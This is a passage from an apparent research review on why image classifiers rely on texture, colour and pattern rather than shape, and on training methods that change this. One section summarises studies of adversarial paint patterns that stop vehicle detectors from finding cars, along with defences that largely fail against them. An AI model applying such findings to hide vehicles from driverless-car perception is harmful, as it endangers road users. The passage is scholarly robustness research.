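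A preliminary version of that work, *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* (2024), reports that new patterns did less harm than new colours or materials. Every model lost some accuracy, and transformers were more accurate than convolutional networks but not necessarily more robust. Results on ImageNet-X are similar for pattern and material but better for colour, perhaps because the edited colours were stranger than those in ordinary photographs. Any faults left by the image generator might also account for part of the loss, although Yin and colleagues filter out the worst images.

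Some tests with strangely coloured objects do not measure recognition. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) asked a vision-language model the colour of many everyday objects, then recoloured each object in one of the five colours the model considered least likely. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 of these pictures, including a blue strawberry and an orange elephant, to study whether a model reports the colour in the picture or the usual one. Its questions name the object, so they cannot show whether a model would have recognised it without being told.

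*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on generated pictures of things that contradict common sense. Some had unusual colours, such as black bananas and purple lions, while others showed floating pianos or cats larger than houses. The questions covered number and position as well as identity. People answered 96 per cent correctly and the best model about 60 per cent, but these totals don't show how much of the gap comes from colour.

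### Cars painted to mislead a detector

Researchers who study attacks on driverless cars design surfaces to stop networks from recognising objects. None of the surfaces described so far had that purpose. The targets are usually object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find. A detector can therefore fail by missing a car or by giving it the wrong label.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, compared three surfaces on the same car: its original paint, a grid of randomly coloured squares, and a pattern designed to defeat a detector called Faster R-CNN. They tested all three in 704 pictures from a driving simulator, then stuck printed versions on a 1:20 model car and filmed it on a turntable.

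The simulator columns in the table give precision, the share of a detector's "car" boxes that overlap the real car closely enough to count as correct. The other columns give the share of video frames in which the detector found the model car.

| Detector | Simulator: original | Simulator: random | Simulator: designed | Model car: original | Model car: random | Model car: designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
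| Faster R-CNN | 87.4% | 75.4% | 9.1% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 9.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 83.9% | 75.7% | 28.0% | 62.5% | 44.3% | 1.1% |
| SSD | 89.3% | 87.3% | 27.6% | 84.1% | 95.5% | 70.5% |
| DETR | 89.3% | 44.1% | 3.2% | 80.7% | 69.3% | 20.5% |
| DINO | 87.4% | 70.6% | 10.0% | 58.0% | 45.5% | 12.5% |
| DDQ | 87.6% | 80.2% | 36.6% | 78.4% | 70.5% | 14.8% |

The random squares are the closest thing in this experiment to an ordinary repainting. In the simulator, they lowered the precision of five of the six detectors by 2 to 17 points and halved that of the sixth, DETR. On the model car, they made no difference to Faster R-CNN, and SSD detected the car more often with the squares than with its original paint. Liu and colleagues did not test repainting the car in one new colour, which would probably affect detection less. The model-car percentages are all multiples of 1/88, so each probably comes from 88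 video frames, and small differences between them mean little.

The designed pattern reduced detection far more, even though five of the six detectors were not used to design it. In the simulator, their precision fell by 51 to 86 points. A pattern that defeats one detector therefore often defeats others, so an attacker may not need access to the detector in the target car. But the effect was uneven, and SSD still found the model car in 70.5 per cent of frames.

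Older designs worked much less well outside the simulator. With one called FCA, meant to hide a whole vehicle, Faster R-CNN still found the model car in 68.2 per cent of frames, and SSD's results improved slightly. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, attribute such failures partly to simplified simulators and partly to designing patterns for average success across viewpoints and lighting, since a pattern can do well on average and still fail from some directions. Their method focuses on the conditions in which a pattern works worst, and it reduced detection by a further 6 to 7 per cent compared with the best rival designs.

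### Vehicles in real photographs

In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) edited vehicles in real photographs to resemble either their immediate surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as sky for an airplane. They scored detectors by average precision, which is high only if a detector finds most of the vehicles and draws few false boxes. On everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 85.6 to 15.0 per cent when vehicles matched their surroundings, and to 16.6 per cent when they matched something typical of the scene.

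These patterns also worked against other models. Patterns designed against Faster R-CNN lowered the score of the detector YOLOv8 from 90.7 to 39.0 per cent. Vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures in words, were asked whether a vehicle was present, and their accuracy fell from 87.5 to 31.8 per cent.

But a vehicle that matches its surroundings can be hard for anyone to find. Fang and colleagues asked people which editing method made the vehicle blend in best, and people usually chose the method Fang and colleagues had developed. That preference doesn't measure how often people would overlook the vehicle. If they would overlook it too, the detector fails partly because the picture lacks evidence of a vehicle, as when a painter copies the background onto a van. Each edit was also made for a single photograph. A moving car would need new paint for each background to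 keep matching its immediate surroundings, though one pattern typical of the scene could work in many places.

It is less clear how well such patterns work on a full-size vehicle in traffic. Fang and colleagues projected their patterns onto 3D-printed models and recorded a clear drop in detector confidence. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes its tests as real-world, but they used 1:24 model cars. Tests on small models don't account for dirt, long viewing distances or the difficulty of covering a real car's bodywork accurately.

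The problem also affects robots. *Tex3D* (2026) applies designed textures to objects that a robot has to handle. The robot's control model turns camera pictures and an instruction into movements. The textures caused failures in about 81 to 88 per cent of trials when the researchers varied conditions such as the camera angle and the object's rotation. Flat printed patches were less reliable, as the robot's failure rate with them fell from 100 to 67.4 per cent when the camera angle changed.

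### Defences

Liu and colleagues measured five defences for Faster R-CNN in terms of how often their pattern still defeated it.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 89.8% |
| Adversarial training (training on deliberately altered pictures) | 75.6% |
| Feature norm clipping (limiting unusually strong features) | 81.4% |
| Spatial smoothing (blurring the picture slightly) | 85.2% |
| Feature squeezing (removing fine detail from the input) | 87.0% |
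| Cutout (training on pictures with parts blanked out) | 89.9% |

Even with the best of these defences, the pattern still worked three times out of four. An attacker who knew the defence could also design a new pattern against the defended detector, and that pattern might succeed more often. *Tex3D* reports that compressing the robot's camera pictures, blurring them or adding noise gave little protection either.

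Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, single out two defences as the most promising: adversarial training and *randomised smoothing*. Smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the commonest label. It comes with a proof, unlike the defences in the table. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label has probability at least p and every other label has probability at most q, no change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

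R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. To measure the size of a change, square the change in every pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.

Repainting an object changes the picture by far more than this guarantee covers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, R is about 1.16. A van that fills a quarter of a 224 × 224 picture covers 12,544 pixels, or 37,632 colour values. If new paint changes each value by 0.5, the total change is 0.5 × √37,632, or about 97, which is more than 80 times R.

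### Average and worst case

The model car shows how average and worst-case invariance can differ. Faster R-CNN found it in 81.8 per cent of frames in its original paint and just as often with a pattern of random squares. If 999 of 1,000 such cars had surfaces that affected detection no more than the squares did, and one had the designed pattern, the detector would find a car in 81.7 per cent of all frames, almost the same as the original rate. It would find the car with the designed pattern in 9.1 per cent of that car's frames.

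Someone with a reason to hide a vehicle would choose its paint deliberately, so testing the detector on a few hundred paint jobs picked at random from those cars could be misleading. The tester would probably miss the designed one and conclude that paint did not matter.

The average and the worst case also need different kinds of evidence. A random sample of paint jobs gives an estimate of the average, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. A successful attack only sets an upper limit on the worst-case detection rate. Liu and colleagues' pattern cut Faster R-CNN's detection rate on that model car to 9.1 per cent, but a better pattern might push it lower. A failed attack is even weaker evidence. FCA's poor results on the model car, taken alone, might have suggested that Faster R-CNN was fairly safe from designed paint.

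## Why do networks rely on surface, and how far does training change this?

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why networks rely on an object's surface. Surface predicts the label in ordinary photographs. It may also be easy to learn, since a small patch is often enough to recognise it. And convolution and pooling may favour small patches whatever the data. All three could be true. New training pictures should help a lot if the photographs are the main cause, and less if the architecture is.

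### How much small patches reveal

A BagNet is a ResNet50 modified so that each of its features depends on only a small square of the picture. It adds up the evidence from all the squares and cannot use long-range relations between them. Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets on ImageNet and on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy in which every picture has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. The table shows how often the correct label was among a network's top five guesses for new pictures from the collection it was trained on.

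| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, squares 33 pixels wide | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, squares 17 pixels wide | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, squares 9 pixels wide | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A network using only squares 9 pixels wide, each covering 0.16 per cent of a 224 × 224 picture, reached 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. A network can therefore classify ordinary photographs fairly well without using global shape. When texture no longer predicted the label, small squares were nearly useless.

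ImageNet's labels might increase networks' reliance on surface, because they include many breeds of dog with similar outlines and different coats. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), with networks that learned their features without labels and used labels only to train a final classifier. In the cue-conflict test, an ordinary ResNet50 had a shape bias of 21.9 per cent. A network trained to detect a picture's orientation scored 32.3 per cent. One trained with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture, scored 37.0 per cent. But a network trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way scored 40.4 per cent, so the alterations probably mattered more than the absence of labels.

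### Which cue a network learns when several would do

In photographs, texture, colour and shape usually all predict the label, so it is hard to tell why a network prefers one of them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, therefore created their own images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In some training sets, two features always went together (every triangle might be red, for example), so either was enough to predict the label. After training AlexNet or ResNet50, they froze the network and trained a simple classifier to read the shape, texture or colour from its activations.

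When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour was much easier to read from the trained network than shape. Shape was easier to read than texture when those two were paired in the same way. The untrained networks already showed this order. Learning one cue sometimes made the other harder to read than it had been before training, even though both were equally predictive.

Another experiment used rows of 32 zeros and ones instead of pictures. Half of each row held a clue that a single layer can extract, and the other half held a clue that takes several layers. A five-layer network relied on the easy clue even when that clue matched the label only 80 per cent of the time and the hard clue matched it 90 per cent of the time. If the same is true of pictures, a few yellow fire engines in the training set might not be enough to make a network switch from colour to shape.

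According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), the experiments do not show whether the results transfer to collections such as ImageNet, and they do not control for how difficult each feature is. With a different set of ten textures, texture might have been easier to learn than shape, so the results are better evidence that networks generally prefer easy cues than that they rank colour, shape and texture in a fixed order.

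Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared shape and texture at equal difficulty, using pictures of a large letter (the shape) made up of many copies of a small one (the texture). They trained AlexNet and ResNet50 to name either the large letter or the small one. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with fewer pictures and less training. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the texture bias comes mainly from training on ImageNet.

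Hermann and colleagues also found that networks with a strong texture bias still carry information about shape. Using the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a simple classifier could identify the shape in 77.9 per cent of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6 per cent. In ResNet50 the figures were 66.2 per cent for shape and 80.9 per cent for texture just before the final pooling step, which averages each feature over the whole picture. Shape became harder to identify after that step, and also in AlexNet's last layers. The architecture is therefore partly responsible for the texture bias, because averaging discards position. Convolution itself seems to matter less. When Hermann and colleagues replaced ResNet50's convolutions with attention over small neighbourhoods, its shape bias was 20.2 per cent, against 23.2 per cent for a matching ordinary version. However, both versions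 still worked from small neighbourhoods, so the comparison does not rule out locality as a cause.

### Is the preference built into the architecture?

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that neither more data nor altered training pictures will remove networks' reliance on surface. The argument rests on a deliberately simple experiment. Every training picture is 28 pixels wide and shows either a square filled with parallel stripes or a circle filled with dots. The objects vary in size and position. Shape and texture each predict the label perfectly, so the training data don't favour either.

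Kayyam trained the networks on 5,000 pictures and tested them in four conditions:

- *Both cues:* new striped squares and dotted circles.
- *Conflict:* squares with dots and circles with stripes.
- *Texture only:* stripes or dots across the whole picture, with no object.
- *Shape only:* a square or circle whose texture gives no clue.

Every network was almost perfect when shape and texture agreed. When they conflicted, accuracy on shape fell sharply because the networks mostly classified by texture. They were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone, so the cue-conflict and suppression methods both indicated that the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

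One of the networks was a sparse convolutional network, which keeps only the strongest responses in a layer and sets the rest to zero. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) reported that this raises shape bias, apparently because the strongest responses carry more information about structure and the weaker ones more about texture. Kayyam's sparse network gained substantially in the conflict and shape-only conditions, but the gain disappeared on textured versions of MNIST and of FashionMNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures. Kayyam treats the sparse network as proof that changing a network's architecture alone can shift the balance between cues, but not as a solution.

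This experiment is good evidence of what a small network does when the data let it use either shape or texture, but weaker evidence that convolution is responsible. Kayyam also tested a vision transformer and a plain network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, and both also classified mostly by texture. This is consistent with stripes and dots being easier to learn than a square and a circle of varying size and position. Hermann and Lampinen gave networks the same choice with other shapes and textures, and found that the networks favoured shape. The two studies measured different things, since Kayyam counted the networks' answers and Hermann and Lampinen examined their features, but together they suggest that the result depends heavily on the particular shapes and textures.

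The opposing evidence comes from studies that keep the architecture fixed and change the training. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet50 depended much less on local shape when trained with a modern recipe. Other kinds of training have raised the same architecture's shape bias on cue-conflict pictures from about 20 per cent to between 60 and 80 per cent. So the architecture does not fix a network's answers. These results do not rule out an initial leaning towards texture, which would matter even if training can overcome it, because it may return wherever the training pictures do not counteract it. Kayyam predicts that altering the training pictures changes a network's behaviour but leaves its mechanism intact, and that the texture bias returns on unfamiliar pictures.

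A separate dispute concerns whether convolutional networks depend more on texture or on shape in the first place. Burgert and colleagues compared the accuracy lost to smoothing with the accuracy lost to shuffling, but shuffling may simply do more damage. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to match the damage. They describe each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a transformation is

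damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they depend more on texture. But blurring also weakened edges. At one typical setting, two measures of edge structure fell to 79 and 57 per cent of their original values. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the transformations and networks they tested, and the same limit probably applies to Burgert and colleagues' ranking.

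### Training on pictures in the style of paintings

Stylized-ImageNet attacks the first cause directly, by making texture useless for predicting the label. Geirhos and colleagues gave each ImageNet picture the style of a random choice from 79,434 paintings. The program runs both images through a trained network and adjusts the photograph's features. If a feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ across the photograph, and mean μₚ and standard deviation σₚ across the painting, each value v becomes

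σₚ × (v − μ)/σ + μₚ

Another network turns the adjusted features back into a picture, which keeps the original image's layout and label but takes its brushwork and colours from the painting. The layout is preserved because high feature values stay high and low ones stay low.

Training only on stylised pictures gave ResNet50 a shape bias of 81 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent. Training on both collections together brought accuracy back to 74.6 per cent, and further training on ordinary pictures raised it to 76.7 per cent, slightly above the original network. The 81 per cent shape bias and the 76.7 per cent accuracy therefore come from different networks.

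Some of the lost accuracy may come from the labels. A van rendered in brushstrokes is still recognisable as a van, but a tabby cat loses the coat pattern that identifies it, and the image is still labelled "tabby". Stylising every class alike therefore trains the network to ignore surface even for classes where it matters.

The network trained only on stylised pictures also handled most distortions better, such as added noise and reduced contrast, but not blur. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to its use of shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested that explanation in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) by raising shape bias another way. They trained ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, on line drawings that a program made from the edges in each photograph. In some versions, they also replaced the means and standard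 deviations of the network's features with random numbers while it trained on photographs, which scrambles the style without using paintings.

| Training pictures, besides ordinary photographs | Accuracy on shuffled pictures | Shape answers on 400 conflict pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 63 |
| Stylised pictures | 38% | 144 |
| Edge drawings | 34% | 155 |
| Edge drawings, with random feature styles | 28% | 193 |

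Low accuracy on shuffled pictures suggests that a network needs the parts in their proper places. By both measures, training on edge drawings made the network rely more on shape than training on stylised pictures did. But only the stylised pictures made it consistently better at recognising objects through noise, blur and simulated weather. Mummadi and colleagues then stylised the edge drawings, which gave the highest shape bias. Blending the original photographs back in gave the best robustness but greatly reduced the shape bias.

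They conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. The experiments used 20 ImageNet classes and one small network, but they separated style variety from shape bias, which earlier work had always changed together. They tested robustness to noise, blur and weather, not to changes in an object's texture, colour or pattern. Better results on distorted pictures are therefore poor evidence that a network ignores these surface features, regardless of its shape bias.

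Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the parameters that rescale and shift its features, which raised its shape bias considerably. The network had apparently already learned shape features but given them little weight. This agrees with what Hermann and colleagues found in AlexNet and ResNet50, and it helps to explain why training can change shape bias so much.

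### Colour distortion, blur, noise and larger crops

Hermann and colleagues tried milder changes to surfaces than painting styles, closer to the variation people see in everyday light. They first examined random cropping, a standard training step that discourages networks from relying on shape. A random crop may cover as little as 8 per cent of a picture, so it often cuts off much of an object's outline but keeps plenty of its texture. Using crops from the centre of each picture instead raised ResNet50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent, though accuracy fell from 76.6 to 70.7 per cent.

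They then combined several changes. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. The last three columns give accuracy on ordinary pictures, on people's sketches of the ImageNet classes and on stylised pictures.

| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary | Sketches | Stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
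| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| + more of the pictures altered | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

Colour distortion did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures and accounted for most of the improvement on sketches. It probably has the fewest drawbacks of these remedies, although in ImageNet-X stronger colour jitter was associated with relatively more errors on unusual poses. In the last two rows, shape bias rose by another 13.5 points, but accuracy on sketches and stylised pictures hardly changed and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell. Even the final network gave the shape label for only 38.3 per cent of the conflict pictures and the texture label for 23.3 per cent, so more than a third of its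 answers matched neither.

### Pictures that mature as an infant's sight does

Newborn babies see a blurred world with little colour or contrast, and their sight improves over years. A network normally trains on sharp, colourful pictures from the start, so it can use fine texture as a cue immediately. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a more human-like start would lead a network to rely on shape. They used measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to degrade the training pictures, gradually reducing the degradation as training went on.

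Their program blurs each picture by an amount that matches sharpness of sight at the simulated age, and mixes it with a grey copy in proportion to how poorly people of that age see colour. For contrast, it splits the picture into waves of different widths and directions and deletes those whose power is below a threshold

T = β × P × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P is the power of the strongest wave, t is the age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how severe the early deletion is and how quickly it eases. When C reaches 1, the threshold is zero and every wave remains. Early in training only strong waves remain, and Lu and colleagues show that, in blurred pictures, these mostly carry an object's overall structure, while the weak ones carry texture.

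The researchers trained ResNet50 on 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34 per cent and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. Their method, with settings that favoured accuracy, raised shape bias to 70 per cent and accuracy to 65.0 per cent. A compromise setting gave a shape bias of 83 per cent but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the settings that most favoured shape gave a shape bias of 90 per cent. The method also raised the shape bias of eight other architectures, including transformers, which counts against the view that new architectures are needed.

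Contrast mattered most. In a smaller version of the experiment, maturing contrast alone produced a shape bias of 73 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for maturing sharpness alone and 85 per cent for all three together. The network gave fewer shape answers when Lu and colleagues used the same degraded pictures in random order, so variety alone does not explain the effect. Most of these comparisons rest on one trained network per condition, which makes small differences unreliable.

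They also tested their networks on pictures of scenes whose parts are arranged to form a familiar shape, much as clouds can form a face. These pictures have little in common with pictures of objects in unusual paint, but a network can find the shape only by combining parts from across the picture.

| Network | Hidden shapes recognised |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet50, stylised pictures | 14.3% |
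| ResNet50, maturing pictures, settings for accuracy | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to look for the shape | 21.2% |
| ResNet50, maturing pictures, settings for shape | 36.2% |

The stylised network did little better than an ordinary one, despite its high score on cue-conflict pictures. The best network still missed almost two shapes in three.

### Guidance from language

A label such as "van" contains no information about what vans are like. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* adds this information in two ways. In *explicit guidance*, a frozen language model (one that does not change during training) turns a written description of each class into a list of numbers. For every pair of training pictures in a batch, the program calculates how similar the network's features are for the two pictures and how similar the descriptions of their classes are. It then adds a penalty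 for the squared difference between these two similarities. *Implicit guidance* replaces the descriptions and penalty with a frozen block from a language model. The picture's features pass through this block before reaching the final classifier, on the theory that the block reshapes them in useful ways.

Both methods made networks more accurate on stylised pictures and more likely to classify by shape when shape and texture conflicted. On the ordinary pictures of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 58.7 per cent to 65.6 with explicit guidance and to 60.0 with implicit guidance. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, paintings and other artistic versions of objects, it rose from 10.6 per cent to 15.0 with explicit guidance and to 12.1 with implicit guidance.

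Guidance had mixed results when colour predicted the label. It hardly helped in a test with ten classes, where each class in the training pictures had its own colour tint. The unguided network scored 16.5 per cent, and the guided ones 18.2 and 18.5. Guidance helped much more with photographs of faces, where the training pictures showed mainly blonde women and men with other hair colours. Accuracy at telling women from men rose from 61.3 to 72.1 per cent with explicit guidance and 75.9 per cent with implicit guidance. For women who were not blonde, it rose from 27.7 to 47.7 and 53.8 per cent respectively.

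A network trained with explicit guidance can still rely on colour, because every picture in a class has the same description. If all the fire engines are red, the network can match the description by looking for red. Guidance can weaken the reliance on colour, as it did with the faces, but the method does not guarantee it.

### Learning what whole pictures look like

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture, p(y | x). A network that also learns p(x), how probable the picture itself is, has to notice much more about it. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* trains one network to do both, using the identity

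log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The same scores serve both purposes. Their relative sizes give the label, and the sum of their exponentials measures how probable the picture is. A number α sets the balance, from 0 for pure classification to 1 for learning only how probable pictures are. The researchers trained 11 networks with the same architecture and data but different values of α, so any consistent difference between the networks must come from α.

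Shape bias rose steadily with α and reached nearly 70 per cent in the best mixed networks. The proposed reason is that stripes may be enough to predict "zebra", but a picture is probable only if the stripes lie on something shaped like an animal. The researchers also used the networks with α of 0.3 or more to adjust conflict pictures step by step, increasing the probability the network assigned to them. The texture faded while the shape remained, and shape bias rose further without retraining.

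Classification must get worse at some point as α approaches 1, since at α = 1 the labels play no part in training. The method also needs a lot of computation. For ImageNet the researchers had to train on compressed versions of the pictures, and they say that training needs careful stabilising. They also cite a 2026 study by Wolff and colleagues, in which blurring the input to an ordinary classifier reproduced part of the human-like behaviour of generative models. Blurring, which takes little computation, may therefore provide some of the same benefit.

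### How far learned invariance extends to new surfaces

The benefit of training on varied surfaces extends to other surfaces to some degree. The stylised network learned from paintings, but its shape bias of 81 per cent was measured on pictures with textures such as elephant skin, which Geirhos and colleagues made with a different program. It also placed the correct label in its top five for 82.6 per cent of ordinary photographs, though it had never trained on them. Training on photographs hardly transferred to stylised pictures, where the same measure gave 16.4 per cent. This is probably because paintings vary far more than the surfaces of real objects.

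Milder changes to the training pictures help less with stylised pictures. Hermann and colleagues combined colour distortion, blur, noise and larger crops, which more than tripled their network's shape bias. The network then placed the correct label in its top five for 28.4 per cent of stylised pictures, up from 17.0 per cent. A network trained on stylised pictures reached 79.0 per cent, so the milder changes closed less than a fifth of the gap.

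An unfamiliar shape can cause more difficulty than an unfamiliar surface. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) tested a vision transformer on conflict pictures with familiar and unfamiliar textures. Its answer matched the shape in 33.8 per cent of pictures when the texture was familiar and 31.7 per cent when it was not. But when the shape was unfamiliar, the share of answers that matched a familiar texture rose from 39.8 to 54.7 per cent. A van of an unusual design in fire-engine red might therefore be harder to classify than an ordinary van in a colour the network has never seen.

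Two networks with the same shape bias may differ on new surfaces, because their bias can depend on different features. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a network that learned from the outputs of a second network, which was trained on recordings from a camera that registers only changes in brightness. The first network has a strong shape bias that depends on edges, and it uses different features from networks trained on stylised pictures, on noise or to resist deliberate changes to pixels. Testing networks on one kind of surface is therefore a poor guide to how they will perform on another, even when their shape bias scores are equal.

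Kayyam's prediction that texture bias returns on unfamiliar pictures is therefore too strong for paintings and conflict textures, but more accurate for colour distortion and blur. None of these experiments repainted a real object, and none of the conflict textures was designed to fool the network being tested. If a classifier has to ignore sign-writing on vans, it is safer to train it on sign-writing or on even more varied patterns.

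## Can invariance be learned without pictures of the same object repainted?

The most direct evidence of whether a classifier ignores texture, colour and pattern comes from counterfactual pairs, such as photographs of the same van in white and in checks. Training can also use such pairs, by penalising a network whenever it gives the two pictures different scores. But collections such as ImageNet almost never contain them, because hardly anyone photographs a vehicle, repaints it and photographs it again from the same spot. These collections do contain many different vans and cars in various colours, and researchers have tried to teach networks invariance from those alone.

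### What an invariant classifier can use

Veitch and colleagues write Z for the attribute that should not matter, which here is paint, and X(z) for the picture the camera would have taken if the paint had been z. A classifier f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Someone still has to decide that paint is irrelevant to the classes in question.

Veitch and colleagues then divide the picture according to what causes each part of it. In a photograph of a van, the outline depends on the type of vehicle, the colour depends on the paint, and the brightness of the bodywork depends on both, because brightness is albedo times shading. They prove that a classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only the part of the picture that Z does not affect. This part need not be a set of pixels. For example, it includes the ratios of brightness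 between points on the bodywork if every permitted repainting replaces one solid colour with another, because the albedo cancels out.

### Does the class cause the picture, or the picture the label?

Without pictures of the same object repainted, nobody can directly check whether a classifier is invariant. Veitch and colleagues instead look for statistical patterns that any invariant classifier must produce on ordinary data. These patterns depend on where the labels come from.

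If the labels come from registration documents, the class causes the appearance, because being a van gives a vehicle the high roof and long sides that the camera records. If a person labels each picture by looking at it, the appearance causes the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the disagreement over the direction of causation in image classification as a conversation between two students. One argues that what the writer had in mind causes the handwritten digit. The other replies that most classifiers imitate human annotators, so the pixels cause the labels.

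The reason the attribute and the label are correlated also matters. They may have a common cause, as when delivery firms buy vans and prefer white paint. Or the correlation may come from how people chose the pictures, for example if a website removed most photographs of coloured vans.

| Direction of cause | Source of the link | What an invariant classifier must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Class causes appearance | Common cause or selection | Same scores for every paint within each class |
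| Appearance causes label | Common cause, no selection | Same scores for every paint overall |
| Appearance causes label | Selection, no common cause | Same scores for every paint within each class |

"Same scores" means the same distribution of scores, not the same score for every vehicle. In symbols, the condition within classes is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y and the overall condition is f(X) ⊥ Z, where Y is the label and ⊥ means "is independent of". The last row also assumes that the paint and the unaffected part of the picture together contain all the picture's information about the label.

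Veitch and colleagues illustrate the overall condition with product reviews. A model predicts whether shoppers will vote a review helpful, and should ignore whether the review is positive. People who buy books may both write more positive reviews and vote "helpful" more often, which links a review's positivity to its helpfulness votes. The condition holds only if the features an invariant model uses, such as the topic, are equally common in positive and negative reviews. It fails for vans and cars if white vehicles are more often van-shaped.

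*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes some sets of coloured handwritten digits in which the label determines the colour, and others in which the two are linked by how the examples were selected. Both kinds can have the same proportions of each colour within a class, so deciding which row applies requires knowing how the data were produced.

### A hundred vans and a hundred cars

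Suppose 90 of 100 vans and 20 of 100 cars are white. A model that ignores paint classifies 80 of the vans and 10 of the cars as vans.

| | Vehicles | Called "van" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White vans | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| Coloured vans | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| White cars | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Coloured cars | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| All white vehicles | 110 | 74 | 67% |
| All coloured vehicles | 90 | 16 | 18% |

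The rates are equal within each class, as they should be if class causes appearance. Overall, the model predicts "van" much more often for white vehicles, but only because more of them are vans. Requiring equal overall rates would wrongly reject this model.

Training a model to meet such a demand could also do harm. Suppose a model ignores paint and labels a share v of vans and a share c of cars as "van". Equal overall rates require (90v + 20c)/110 = (10v + 80c)/90, which holds only if v = c, so the model could not distinguish vans from cars. A model that distinguishes them can meet the demand only by using the paint, for example by labelling white vans as "van" less often than coloured ones.

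The invariant model is right about 80 vans and 90 cars, an accuracy of 85 per cent. A rule that calls every white vehicle a van is right about 90 vans and 80 cars, which is also 85 per cent. Accuracy on these vehicles therefore can't be used to tell which rule a model follows. In a town where only 30 of the 100 vans are white, the invariant model still scores 85 per cent, but the colour rule drops to 55. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) gives the general reason. If predictions are independent of the attribute within each class, overall performance depends only on the model's predictions for each class and how common the classes are.

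### Turning the condition into a penalty

A training program can enforce either condition by adding a penalty to the usual prediction error:

total = prediction error + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Veitch and colleagues use the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, which measures how far apart two sets of scores are. Let k be a similarity that equals 1 for two identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

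MMD² = average k(white, white) + average k(coloured, coloured) − 2 × average k(white, coloured)

where each average runs over pairs of pictures. The result is zero when white and coloured vehicles have the same distribution of scores. For the overall condition, the program computes one MMD from all the vehicles. For the condition within classes, it computes one for vans and another for cars, then adds them. Someone must record the paint of each training vehicle, but the finished classifier needs only the picture.

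Training programs usually process a small batch of pictures at a time, which makes the calculation within classes unreliable. Coloured vans are 5 per cent of the vehicles in the example, so a batch of 64 contains about three. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, avoid splitting the batch by class. They give each picture the weight

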